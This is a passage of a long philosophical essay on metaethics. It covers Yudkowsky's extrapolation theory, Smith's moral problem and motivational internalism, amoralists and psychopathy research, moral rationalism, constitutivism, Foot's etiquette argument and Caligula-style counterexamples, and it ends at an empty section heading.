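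### Moral knowledge or no authority

Critics also present theories of this kind with a dilemma about how extrapolation is supposed to improve a mind. If it gives the mind better moral judgement, the definition of "right" relies on the idea of good moral judgement and is circular. If it makes only non-moral improvements, such as more facts, more time and fewer errors of reasoning, it is unclear why the resulting verdicts should have authority, since a cruel person who learned more facts and reasoned more carefully might just become more effective at being cruel.

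Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's, openly takes the first option. He says that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. These correspond to moral principles, for example that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. He can use evaluative words because he wants to explain how the reasons for moral beliefs can also be reasons for acting on them. An analytic descriptivist has to avoid such words, so she cannot define the ideal conditions this way.

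Yudkowsky can restrict extrapolation to *valid* arguments without making the same move, because he can let the speaker's own mind supply the standard of validity. Arbital's version counts an argument as valid if it meets conditions that we would endorse for telling valid arguments from ones that merely change our minds. The definition then avoids the circle because it describes the speaker's standards without using them, much as a historian can describe a legal code without agreeing with it. It also makes the result depend more on the route that extrapolation takes, because the standards Clara would endorse may depend on which book she has read.

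So Yudkowsky has to defend the second option. One defence is that even a correct definition of "right" can leave us wondering whether the acts it picks out are really right, as the paradox of analysis shows. He adds that when someone asks why happiness is good, "good" already stands for a list that includes happiness, so the question is like asking why 4 = 4. These are reasonable answers to a critic who doubts the definition, but they do not satisfy one who accepts it for the sake of argument and asks why she should care about what it picks out.

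A better defence is that extrapolation starts from things she already cares about. If she wants to help her friend, she has reason to find out what is in the refrigerator, because that affects what would help him. Likewise, anyone who cares about justice or suffering has reason to want to know what those concerns would imply if she understood the facts, without an outside authority telling her to comply.

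This is convincing for small improvements and less so for large ones. Clara can reasonably trust her own judgement after a night's sleep, but it is much less obvious that she should defer to what she would think after a million years of argument, by which time she might regard her present loves as childish. She could answer that she trusts each step along the way, but she would first need to know a good deal about the steps.

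The defence also gives the cruel person no reason to stop. He starts from different concerns, and his extrapolated self may still enjoy cruelty. Yudkowsky would say that the man acts wrongly, and on his theory that would be true, but it need not matter to the man. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that he cannot restore the hope of moral arguments that would persuade every possible mind, including one that wanted only to make paperclips. His theory gives morality the authority of a person's own values, better understood. Critics who want moral facts to give every rational agent a reason to act are right that extrapolation does not do this.

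## From moral belief to motivation

Yudkowsky's cruel man could correctly work out that he is acting wrongly and still not mind, but most people would. If a woman decides that eating meat is wrong, her friends expect her to eat less of it, and if she goes on happily ordering steak, they may doubt that she meant what she said. Other beliefs don't have this effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, believing that an antibiotic cures an infection does not by itself move anyone to take it. They would also have to believe that they have the infection and want to get rid of it. If moral judgements are beliefs about things that people could describe without moral words, it is puzzling that they motivate people so reliably.

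### Smith's moral problem

Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the three claims that gave his 1994 book its title. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. A judgement such as "it is right for me to keep this promise" expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that an act is right has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
3. A person has motivation to act only if she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are "distinct existences".

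Suppose Ann judges that it is right to keep her promise. By claim 1, she has a belief. By claim 3, she could have that belief without any desire that would lead her to keep the promise, and then she would have no motivation to keep it. But claim 2 seems to exclude this. Smith classifies metaethical theories by how they respond:

| Philosopher | Are moral judgements beliefs? | Do they necessarily motivate? | Does motivation need a separate desire? |
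|---|---|---|---|
| A. J. Ayer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippa Foot | Yes | No | Yes |
| John McDowell | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michael Smith | Yes | Yes, in rational people | Yes |

Ayer gives the simplest account of how moral judgements motivate. If calling theft wrong expresses disapproval of it, the speaker already has an attitude that tends to keep her from stealing. Foot is an externalist, which here means she thinks moral judgements motivate only people who happen to care about morality. McDowell thinks a virtuous person's understanding of a situation can motivate her without a separate desire.

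Claim 3 comes from Hume, and its defenders often appeal to a difference in "direction of fit". Someone who finds the refrigerator empty ought to stop believing that there is milk in it, but need not stop wanting milk. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them, so it is hard to see how one state could do both. McDowell's allies reply that it could if it had two contents. A virtuous person might believe *that her friend ought to get help* and, in the same state of mind, desire *that her friend get help*.

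Russ Shafer-Landau appeals to experience, describing someone who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school and then finds that she never wanted to be one. He thinks her false belief about her desires explains why she enrolled. A follower of Hume can answer that she wanted something else, such as to please her parents, or that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like. These explanations are at least as natural as his.

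Jackson and Pettit cannot accept Ayer's solution, and McDowell's does not suit them well either. If wrongness is a descriptive property, to believe that an act is wrong is to believe that it has this property. Many people can believe that an act causes pain, or breaks an agreement, without caring. Analytic descriptivists therefore have good reason to look for a weaker version of claim 2.

### How strong the connection is

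Claim 2 is a form of motivational internalism. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, describe how philosophers have weakened it in response to counterexamples. There are three main versions:

- Unconditional internalism: anyone who judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it, whatever her state of mind.
- Conditional internalism: she has some motivation to do it if she meets a further condition, such as being practically rational.
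- Communal internalism: her judgement counts as moral only if judgements of that kind motivate people in her community, although it may not motivate her.

Depression seems to be a counterexample to unconditional internalism. A man who has always given to charity may become so depressed that he no longer feels any inclination to give, while still thinking that he should. Conditional internalists can allow this by restricting their claim to people whose minds are working normally. But they have to explain what "normally" means, because if it just means that people's moral judgements motivate them, the claim is trivially true.

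Smith's condition is practical rationality, and he uses it to reconcile his three claims. In his view, to judge an act right is to believe that everyone would want it done in those circumstances if they were fully rational. Someone who believes this but doesn't want to do the act is irrational, and she can resolve the conflict by acquiring the desire or giving up the belief. If she acquires the desire, it motivates her in the ordinary way, together with her beliefs about how to satisfy it. Her judgement is therefore a belief, it motivates her if she is rational, and the motivation still comes from a desire.

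The solution is consistent, but it depends on a demanding account of what "right" means. Smith admits that if fully rational people would not all want the same things, nothing has the property that moral judgements ascribe. In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) rejects the more basic assumption that people have reason to do what they would desire to do if they were fully rational. He also thinks Smith fails to show that people who are unmoved by their own moral beliefs are always irrational. Whether they are depends on what reasons people have.

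Communal internalism ties moral belief to motivation in a community as a whole, so an individual can hold a moral belief without being moved by it. Suppose a woman who used to devote herself to others now cares only about herself. She may have lost her motivation but still believe that a life of service is good. It is harder to say that a whole community has moral beliefs if its members sort acts into "right" and "wrong" much as we do but have never been moved by the difference. Some externalists insist that even these people could be making moral judgements, so the case is not decisive.

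Jon Tresan explains the communal version with an analogy. Every planet orbits a star because we don't call an object a planet unless it does, not because of what planets are made of. Similarly, a belief may count as a moral judgement only if beliefs with the same content motivate people in the believer's community. The belief itself need not have any more power to motivate than other beliefs, so Tresan's proposal is compatible with almost any cognitivist theory. Björklund and colleagues note that Jackson hinted at this kind of view in 1998.

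Some forms of internalism, including communal internalism, imply little about moral facts. If Tresan is right, people in the unmoved community do not make moral judgements. But they could still correctly believe that certain acts have the property we call wrongness, much as astronomers could correctly describe a round object that orbits nothing, even though they would not call it a planet.

### Jackson and Pettit's account

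The output clauses in Jackson and Pettit's definition allow exceptions, so a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. But the clauses still restrict which properties can be rightness and wrongness, since beliefs about these properties must generally influence what people do.

One difficulty is that people can think of the same property in different ways. Suppose maximising happiness is the property that fills the "right" place. A Kantian who believes that a lie would maximise happiness might feel no inclination to tell it, but feel inclined to tell it if she came to believe that it was right. The output clause has to be about people who think of the property in the second way, and the definition must describe that way of thinking without using the word "right".

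Van Roojen reads Jackson and Pettit as wanting the connection between moral belief and motivation to hold even when the belief is false. Their definition seems to make this difficult, because a person can apparently believe that an act has the property that fills the "right" place and remain unmoved. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), Jackson and Pettit reply that there are two ways of believing the same thing.

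The first way is intellectual. Suppose Bob has a complete list of the clauses of folk morality. He investigates Ann's broken promise, finds that it has the property that fills the "wrong" place, and concludes that it was wrong. He understands every concept in the definition and applies each correctly, but nothing in his reasoning requires him to care.

The second way is to be disposed to think and act as the definition would lead one to expect. Ann has never seen a list of clauses, but she treats similar promises alike, thinks fairer options are more likely to be right, and tends to want and choose what she takes to be right. For Jackson and Pettit, these dispositions *are* her belief, so someone who believes in this way has some tendency to be motivated. An ideal believer would believe in both ways.

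This explains why philosophers disagree about claim 2. Internalists are thinking of people like Ann, and externalists of people like Bob. It also fits Jackson and Pettit's account of how children learn moral words.

The explanation is less satisfying as an account of why moral beliefs motivate. If Ann's belief partly consists in a tendency to want what is right, then saying that the belief motivates her partly repeats that she has this tendency. A follower of Hume could also say that Ann has beliefs like Bob's and a separate desire to act on them. Suppose she lost the tendency to want what is right but kept all her other dispositions. If she would still believe that breaking the promise was wrong, then motivation is not necessary even to the practical way of believing. If she would not, Jackson and Pettit need to explain why that one disposition matters more than the rest.

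In their 2023 chapter, Jackson and Pettit try to explain the connection between moral belief and motivation by its usefulness. They discuss Samuel Alexander's theory from the 1890s, which compares the feeling of obligation to pain. Pain draws attention to an injury and makes people protect it. Alexander thought that the feeling of obligation likewise arises when someone could do something very useful to society, and makes her do it. Jackson and Pettit object that there is no such feeling. They say that people have beliefs about what they ought to do, and only sometimes feel pangs of conscience when they ignore them.

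Jackson and Pettit keep Alexander's idea that morality must affect behaviour to be useful. But moral beliefs need only have a general tendency to motivate people, so a community can benefit from moral language even if some of its members are indifferent. Jackson and Pettit prefer this modest output clause to one that requires moral beliefs to motivate everybody, because there might be nothing that satisfies the stronger clause.

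### The amoralist

An amoralist makes sincere moral judgements but is completely unmoved by them. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives the example of a man named Patrick in the 1999 paper *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation*. According to R. Jay Wallace's (2001) commentary on the paper, Patrick is as good at moral thinking as anyone else but shows no sign of caring whether he acts on his conclusions. He might agree that people have an obligation to help strangers who face political persecution, and then do nothing when he could easily help one.

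If Patrick is possible, unconditional internalism is false. Hare suggested that people like him use "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. That is plausible for a criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was wrong. It is less plausible for an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around him. Suppose Patrick lives among people who think eating meat is acceptable. He finds a flaw in their arguments and concludes that it is wrong, but still has steak for dinner. He can't mean that his neighbours call eating meat wrong, because he knows they don't.

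Hare's defenders could say that by "wrong" Patrick means what his neighbours *would* call wrong if they reasoned better. But then he is using the word much as Jackson thinks everyone uses it, to refer to what fits the moral theory that people would reach after reflection. So an analytic descriptivist can hardly deny that this is a real moral judgement.

Smith suggests instead that amoralists have not mastered moral concepts. In *The Moral Problem* he imagines someone blind from birth who uses a machine to apply colour words reliably. Some people will deny that she has fully mastered "red", however accurate she is, because she has never had the experience connected with the word. Smith thinks the same may be true of Patrick and "right". The comparison shows that correct use need not be enough for mastery. But the blind person can know that a tomato is red even if she lacks part of the concept,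 and by the same reasoning Patrick can know that eating meat is wrong.

Svavarsdóttir also argues that the burden of proof is on internalists. One possible explanation of Patrick's behaviour is that he makes moral judgements and doesn't care. Internalists exclude this explanation in advance, so she thinks they have to justify excluding it, and they can't do so by assuming internalism. Wallace finds this persuasive. An internalist might answer that the meanings of words exclude some explanations, just as nobody has to consider whether a certain bachelor is married. But that answer works only if internalism is as obvious as the fact that bachelors are unmarried, and it clearly isn't.

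Wallace distinguishes two ways in which Patrick could be unmoved by his obligation to help. Patrick might agree that the obligation gives him a strong reason to help but be too depressed to care, in which case Wallace would call him irrational. Or Patrick might deny that moral obligations give him any reason to act. He could deny this without misunderstanding the word "obligation", since Wallace thinks that even if morality does give everyone reasons, it doesn't do so by definition.

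### Smith's fetishism argument

Externalists still have to explain why people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson convinces her that it is permissible, and Jones, who is a good and strong-willed person, stops protesting. An internalist can say that her new judgement changed her motives. Smith thinks an externalist can explain the change only by saying that Jones has a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

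Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person. A good man wants to comfort his grieving wife because he cares about her. If he wanted to comfort her only because it was right and he wanted to do whatever was right, there would be something cold about him. Smith calls being motivated only in this way "a fetish or moral vice".

Copp offers externalists another explanation. A good person could have a disposition to form desires directly when she forms moral beliefs. When Jones came to believe that women should be free to choose, she would have begun to want them to have that freedom for its own sake. The disposition would have caused her desire, but she wouldn't want women to have the freedom *in order to* do what is right. Externalists can offer this explanation whether or not all good people have such a disposition.

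Svavarsdóttir defends the desire to be moral, which Smith criticises. She thinks good people have this desire but also care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love. A woman might first visit a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to, and later because she likes him. Her desire to be moral helped her to acquire the second motive, but that motive no longer depends on it.

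These replies seem right, and moral uncertainty provides a further reason to accept them. A doctor who doesn't know whether she should tell a patient the truth may lie awake trying to work it out. She cares about the patient, but she can't decide which option to prefer on that basis alone. We would naturally say that she wants to do the right thing, whichever it is, and few people would think less of her for it. If analytic descriptivists are right, she wants to do whatever has a certain property but doesn't yet know which option has it. That desire is no more a fetish than wanting to give the patient whichever drug will cure him.

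### Psychopathic offenders

Externalists sometimes offer real people as examples of amoralists. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression. Psychopaths are known for lacking guilt and concern for others, but they are counterexamples to internalism only if they make moral judgements. Psychologists' studies of how they judge acts are therefore relevant.

Several of these studies use the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Even young children tend to say that hitting another child would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, tested ten psychopathic patients and ten others in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths distinguished much less between the two kinds of rule, and they were less likely to mention harm to victims when explaining why something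 was wrong. They tended to say that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong even with permission, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as only a breach of convention. He suggested that they may have wanted to show that they had learned the rules.

Later results were less favourable to the idea that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups thought it less acceptable to harm someone through direct physical contact than in a more impersonal way, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers resembled that of the other groups. But with only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

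In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested Blair's distinction again with 109 prisoners. They changed the task so that calling everything a moral wrong would no longer make a participant look good. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, although IQ and some components of the score predicted performance. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to differences in moral judgement.

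So most psychopathic offenders can probably tell which acts are wrong about as well as other people can. This doesn't show that they are amoralists in the philosophers' sense. A participant could do well on these tasks by knowing which acts other people condemn, as Hare's reply would lead us to expect. The tasks also don't measure motivation. A man may hurt someone despite feeling slightly reluctant, and unconditional internalism requires only that slight reluctance.

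Research on brain injury has led to a similar dispute. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, make normal moral judgements without being moved by them. Michael Cholbi replied that it is unclear whether these patients have moral beliefs and whether they lack moral motivation, and so did Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine. Kennett and Fine also argued that psychopaths' moral judgements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts, a claim that the later studies of offenders make harder to defend. Cholbi has since questioned the example of depression too, arguing that people with depression do not lose moral motivation in the way philosophers assume.

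### Asking people about the unmoved

Another approach is to ask people who are not philosophers whether someone without moral motivation can make moral judgements. Shaun Nichols described a psychopath to such people, and most said that the man understood moral requirements. Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, also found little support for the best-known forms of internalism.

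Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, tried to replicate Nichols's study and got quite different results. They then ran a series of surveys designed to avoid problems they had found in his method. People were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understood* that an act was wrong than that he *believed* it was wrong. The researchers concluded that a majority of their participants had an internalist idea of moral belief in at least some sense. Two of them, Strandberg and Björklund, had also run the 2013 study, so the difference is unlikely to come only from the researchers' own sympathies, and it seems to depend a good deal on how the question was asked.

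These surveys matter more to Jackson and Pettit than to a follower of Moore. If moral words get their meaning from what ordinary people believe about morality, those people's views about motivation are direct evidence about the output clauses. But first reactions are only a starting point for mature folk morality, and people may not all have the same concept. Ragnar Francén, another of the 2015 researchers, has suggested that philosophers disagree about amoralists because their concepts of moral judgement differ. If so, internalism could be true of only some of these concepts.

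The psychological evidence has a different limitation. One real person who made a sincere moral judgement without any motivation would refute unconditional internalism, because it rules out such a person. But to recognise that person, researchers would already have to know whether a judgement without motivation can count as moral. Antti Kauppinen has argued that, for this reason, internalists and externalists will interpret the same patients differently.

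Evidence about how moral judgement usually works could still support internalism as a claim about human psychology. The philosopher Jesse Prinz draws on studies of emotion, moral development and psychopathy to argue that moral judgements are dispositions to have certain emotions, which motivate people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2015 collection on internalism, this debate is especially suitable for testing philosophical theories against data. If Prinz is right, human beings who make moral judgements will normally have some motivation to act on them. It would not follow that every possible mind that makes moral judgements must have such motivation.

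## Whether every rational agent has reason to be moral

Patrick, the amoralist, thinks he ought to help persecuted strangers but does nothing. He may still have a reason to help them, just as the smoker with the cough has a reason to stop. People can also feel moved to do things they have no reason to do, such as checking a door again when they know it is locked. Someone could therefore reject every form of motivational internalism and still hold that Patrick is ignoring an excellent reason to help.

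Moral rationalists hold that a moral requirement gives every rational agent a reason to comply, whatever that agent cares about, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh it. Finlay points out that people also speak of legal reasons and reasons of chess, such as a player's reason to make a move that will provoke a rash reply. He calls the standards behind such reasons formally normative, and contrasts them with the robust kind that philosophers think bears on what a person really should do. Morality trivially gives everyone reasons in the formal sense, since these are only reasons by its own standards, so moral rationalists must mean reasons in the robust sense.

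### The case for moral rationalism

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) supports moral rationalism by pointing out that it sounds self-contradictory to say that an act is morally wrong but that there is no reason not to do it. He imagines someone who spends all her time making art when she could do more good in other ways. Hare was a utilitarian who thought reasons depend on desires, so he would have to call her conduct wrong while allowing that she may have had no reason to act differently.

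This is evidence about what people normally mean by "wrong", but most people who use the word already care about morality. The contradiction is harder to hear when the person being judged doesn't. "The emperor was wrong to torture his prisoners, though nothing he cared about gave him a reason to stop" sounds bleak but not contradictory.

Blame provides a better argument for rationalism. People who blame a man for breaking a promise seem to think that he should have kept it, not only that they would have liked him to. If he could truthfully answer that he had no reason to keep it, it would be strange to go on blaming him. Opponents can reply that blame itself often gives people a reason to keep their promises, since most people want others to respect them. But this reply doesn't cover a man who doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. His neighbours can condemn him and protect themselves from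 him, but opponents may have to admit that blaming him in the full sense is a mistake.

### Williams, and Smith's appeal to convergence

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that reasons depend on what an agent already wants. As Smith summarises it, people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if their wants were beyond rational criticism. The only grounds for such criticism are that a person's beliefs are false or unjustified, or that she fails to take the means to what she wants. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to drink the petrol, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was.

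On this view, a desire for something for its own sake, which Smith calls an intrinsic desire, is not open to criticism. Suppose a husband is cruel to his wife and would still want to be cruel if he knew every fact. Williams thought we could call him selfish or brutal, but could not truly say that he has a reason to treat her better.

The argument is attractive because a reason ought to be something a person could act on. If no amount of good reasoning could bring the husband to act on a consideration, it is unclear what calling it *his* reason adds. But rationalists can accept this requirement and say that good reasoning would lead him to care about his wife's suffering. The two sides then disagree about what good reasoning includes.

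Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that rational deliberation includes more than Williams allowed. On his account, fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and they deliberate well. Part of deliberating well is trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified. For instance, a woman who wants to help her cousin, a neighbour's child and a lost tourist may realise that a general concern for people makes sense of all three desires. She may then come to care about people she has never met, and so acquire a new intrinsic desire by reasoning.

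Smith also claimed that everyone who reasoned in this way would converge on the same desires about what to do in any circumstances. He needs this claim because he defines right acts as those that everyone would want done if fully rational. If the claim is true, moral rationalism follows, since the cruel husband's fully rational self would want him to stop.

People have sometimes come to agree through moral argument, as they did about slavery, which is some evidence for convergence among human beings. But Smith needs convergence among all possible rational agents, and coherence alone doesn't seem to produce it. A man who wants to hurt his brother, his neighbour and his dog can also unify these desires by developing a general love of hurting. Smith has since concluded that the book gave the wrong account of how reasoning can criticise intrinsic desires, and he now looks for a better one in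 the nature of agency.

### Arguments from agency

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, thinks that to act, rather than merely be pushed about by impulses, is to make oneself into a unified agent. She thinks people can do this only by following principles that they could will everyone to follow. Since nobody can avoid acting, she concludes that these principles are unavoidable too. Philosophers call such arguments constitutivist because they derive reasons from what constitutes an agent.

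Smith's argument starts from less. He assumes only that agents have some knowledge of the world and some ability to get what they want. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and can realise its intrinsic desires.
2. An ideal agent has both abilities to the greatest possible extent and exercises them robustly. Its success isn't a matter of luck, so it would still do well if things had been somewhat less favourable.
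3. Agents exist over time, and an agent's earlier self can deceive or obstruct its later self. If the earlier self just happens not to want to, the later self's success is partly luck.
4. So an ideal agent must want to have these abilities, and must want not to interfere with its own later use of them.
5. Agents are vulnerable to one another in the same way. So an ideal agent has to live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
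6. What an actual agent has reason to do is what its ideal counterpart would want it to do in its circumstances.
7. So every agent has a reason to help others to have these abilities and a reason not to interfere with their use.

Smith thinks that followers of Williams already accept step 6, provided that "ideal" means well informed and effective at getting what one wants. They also say that an ideal agent could have any intrinsic desires. If steps 3 to 5 are correct, those two claims contradict each other.

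The reasons in step 7 hold whatever an agent wants, which for Kant was the mark of a moral reason. Smith adds a third, non-moral reason for people to satisfy whatever other intrinsic desires they have. An act is wrong if the moral reasons against it are strong enough to settle what the agent has most reason to do. Everyone has reason to help infants and any creature that can learn about its surroundings and pursue what it wants. Smith also thinks that one can describe an ideal agent in natural terms, so he concludes that moral facts are natural facts.

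Some of the argument's results are vague. Extreme agony can stop a person from acting at all, so causing it is clearly interference, while causing a barely noticeable pain is not. Smith accepts that there is no exact point between them where interference begins.

Step 5 is the hardest to accept. An emperor might have thick walls, large stores of grain and guards whose families have served his for generations. He would be well protected against other people's bad intentions, even if things were somewhat worse, without caring about anyone else's abilities. Smith would reply that the emperor is lucky to have such guards, and that an ideal agent can't depend on luck. But every finite agent depends on something outside itself. Smith's ideal agents depend on having each other, which also looks like luck. Smith needs to explain why protection has to come from what all agents want simply as agents,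 and nothing in step 1 seems to require it.

### The shmagent

David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised an objection that applies to all arguments of this kind. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aims or motives an agent must have. If Korsgaard tells it that no one can be an agent without trying to constitute herself, it can grant the point and ask why it should be an agent. Similarly, anyone who moves a bishop along a row has stopped playing chess, but that gives her no reason to move it diagonally unless she has a reason to play chess. Enoch concluded that constitutivists need a prior reason to be an agent, and that they can't get it from the nature of agency.

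Nobody can quit agency the way they can quit a game of chess, because someone who asks for a reason is already deliberating, and only agents deliberate. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a more direct reply, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right. Human beings have reason to drink water because their bodies need it, and they don't need a further reason to be human.

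These replies work better against the shmagent than against the emperor. The emperor knows that he is an agent and likes being one, but he asks why he should want what an *ideal* agent would want. Although he can't simply decline to be an agent, he can easily decline to be an ideal one. Smith holds that reasons get their authority from the standards internal to agency, and he can point out that Williams also relies on an idealised version of the agent. But Williams's idealised emperor has the actual emperor's aims and more information, so it is easy to see why the emperor might listen to him. Smith's idealised emperor has acquired a concern for everyone, and the actual emperor can reasonably ask why that person's wishes should count for him.

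In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a related argument against realists, that even if people know many truths about what they ought to do, this knowledge doesn't settle what to do. If he is right, a proof of moral rationalism would give the emperor another fact to consider, but wouldn't settle what to do. A rationalist can answer that anyone who admits he has a decisive reason to stop, and carries on, is irrational. This is a real criticism of the emperor, though it won't necessarily stop him.

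### Foot on etiquette

Long before Enoch, Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that people can reject morality without any failure of reason. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of something they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home and then learn that he isn't going home, we withdraw the advice, but we don't withdraw "you should not have lied to her" when we learn that honesty would have brought the liar nothing he wanted.

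Foot noticed that the rules of etiquette and of clubs are like the second example. In her time, etiquette required people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they thought the rule was nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise on learning that the man is about to resign. Yet hardly anyone thinks these rules automatically give people reasons to act. So the fact that a "should" applies to everyone does not show that everyone has a reason to comply.

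Philippa Foot knew of no good argument that the moral "should" is different from the "should" of etiquette. In her view, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and an immoral person need not do that. He can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She suspected that morality feels inescapable because of how strictly people teach it to children. People can feel that they *have* to be moral when there is no special sense in which they do, just as they can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are.

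Foot's argument is a convincing reply to anyone who infers universal reasons from the way moral language works, but it does less to show that there are no such reasons. Foot assumes that people act irrationally only when they defeat their own purposes. Williams thought something similar, but Smith denies it. Etiquette and morality also differ in what is at stake. If someone wonders why she should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, we may struggle to tell her anything. If she wonders why she shouldn't torture people, we can point to what it does to them. Foot would agree that this moves anyone who cares about other people, and would ask what makes it a reason for someone who doesn't.

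Some critics thought Foot's view would destroy morality. She replied that people can want others to be well, free and fairly treated without first believing that reason requires it. She said the citizens of Leningrad were not troubled during the siege by the thought that their defence against the Germans depended only on one another's loyalty and devotion. She suggested that moral people might similarly think of themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice. She later abandoned the view, but her reply still answers the fear that decent people will stop being decent if moral rationalism is false.

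### Caligula and future Tuesdays

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a more extreme version of the emperor in the earlier examples, an ideally coherent Caligula who aims above all to make others suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, his aims fit together perfectly, and he would keep them after any amount of reflection. Sharon Street accepts that such a man would have reason to torture people, because she thinks reasons come from what an agent already values. On her view, someone who cared only about counting blades of grass would likewise have reason to count them.

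Many philosophers find this conclusion about Caligula incredible. Parfit tried to show that some aims are irrational in themselves, even if the person who has them is perfectly coherent. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone else does, except those on future Tuesdays. This man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much each would hurt and that he himself would suffer it. He has made no mistake about the facts or about how to achieve his aims, yet his preference seems absurd.

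Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, and her defence depends on how we fill in the details. She distinguishes two readings, according to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one of them, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled the operation, so his earlier self and his Tuesday self are effectively in conflict. Williams's followers can explain some of the absurdity, since the man keeps arranging things that he will soon wish he hadn't. Smith can explain more of it, because agony interferes with the Tuesday self's ability to act, and by step 4 an ideal agent would not want to do that to itself.

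These changes of preference complicate the case, so the post recommends a different reading, in which the man screams through the operation but never changes his mind about having chosen it. His choice still seems irrational to most people, and Williams's theory can't easily explain why. If it is irrational, Parfit has shown that the theory leaves something out.

Parfit's example doesn't show that Caligula is irrational too. The man in the example cares about his own pain but makes an exception for Tuesdays, for no reason that he could give. Caligula doesn't seem to make an arbitrary exception. He may care about his own pain and enjoy everyone else's, but the difference between himself and others, unlike the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday, affects nearly everything in his life. A rationalist could still argue that this difference is irrelevant to whether pain is bad, as many moral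 philosophers have tried to do, but that would take a separate argument.

Street also argues that anyone who believes in value-independent reasons should be worried. If there is one true set of reasons, and countless coherent people have values that don't match it, then expecting our own values to match it seems like expecting to win a lottery. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because we know that each lottery ticket has an equal chance, but nobody has shown that "torture is good" is as likely to be true as "torture is bad". A realist can therefore stay confident that Caligula is mistaken. But Caligula can be confident for the same sort of reason, and the realist has no argument that would show him, on his own terms, that he is wrong.

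### Moral facts that leave people cold

Rationalists would like to say that Caligula is missing something. In the essay that includes the obligation to maximise helium, mentioned earlier in connection with Yudkowsky, Carlsmith considers the possibility that we are the ones missing something, and that even a perfect understanding of reality would not make us care about it. He asks what a person should do all things considered, and compares three views, which the table applies to Caligula.

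| View | Does what Caligula should do depend on what he values? | Would perfect understanding bring his values into line with what he should do? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | No | A person could understand a value completely and see nothing appealing in it |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | It is hard to explain how learning a fact could reshape anyone's values |
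| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | If his values survive reflection, he should go on torturing |

Carlsmith cares more about the difference between the first view and the other two than about the difference between the two kinds of realism and anti-realism, which most philosophers consider the important one. On the second and third views, what he should do always matches what the wisest version of himself would want, so he can pursue both wholeheartedly. On the first, he might learn everything and still find the right values alien. If making helium were right, for example, he could do it out of duty but would never see why it was worth doing.

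This is a good reason to hope that the first view is false, but it isn't evidence that the view is false. It does cast doubt on the idea that such facts would have authority over us. If people understood helium perfectly and still found nothing in it to care about, saying that they "should" maximise it would seem to add little except the word. A defender of the first view can say that these people's motives would be defective, much as a psychopath's are. But we think a psychopath's motives are defective partly because we can see what he is ignoring, and in the helium case nobody could see what they were ignoring.

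This is less of a problem for analytic descriptivists, because their definition excludes many alien moralities. "Right" can't refer to maximising helium, which has nothing to do with promises, cruelty or fairness and so fails nearly all the input clauses. It also fails the output clauses, because believing that an act will produce helium doesn't generally move people to do it. So moral facts could hardly fail to motivate most human beings. They could still fail to motivate some agents, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether those agents have reason to care.

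### What the definition leaves open

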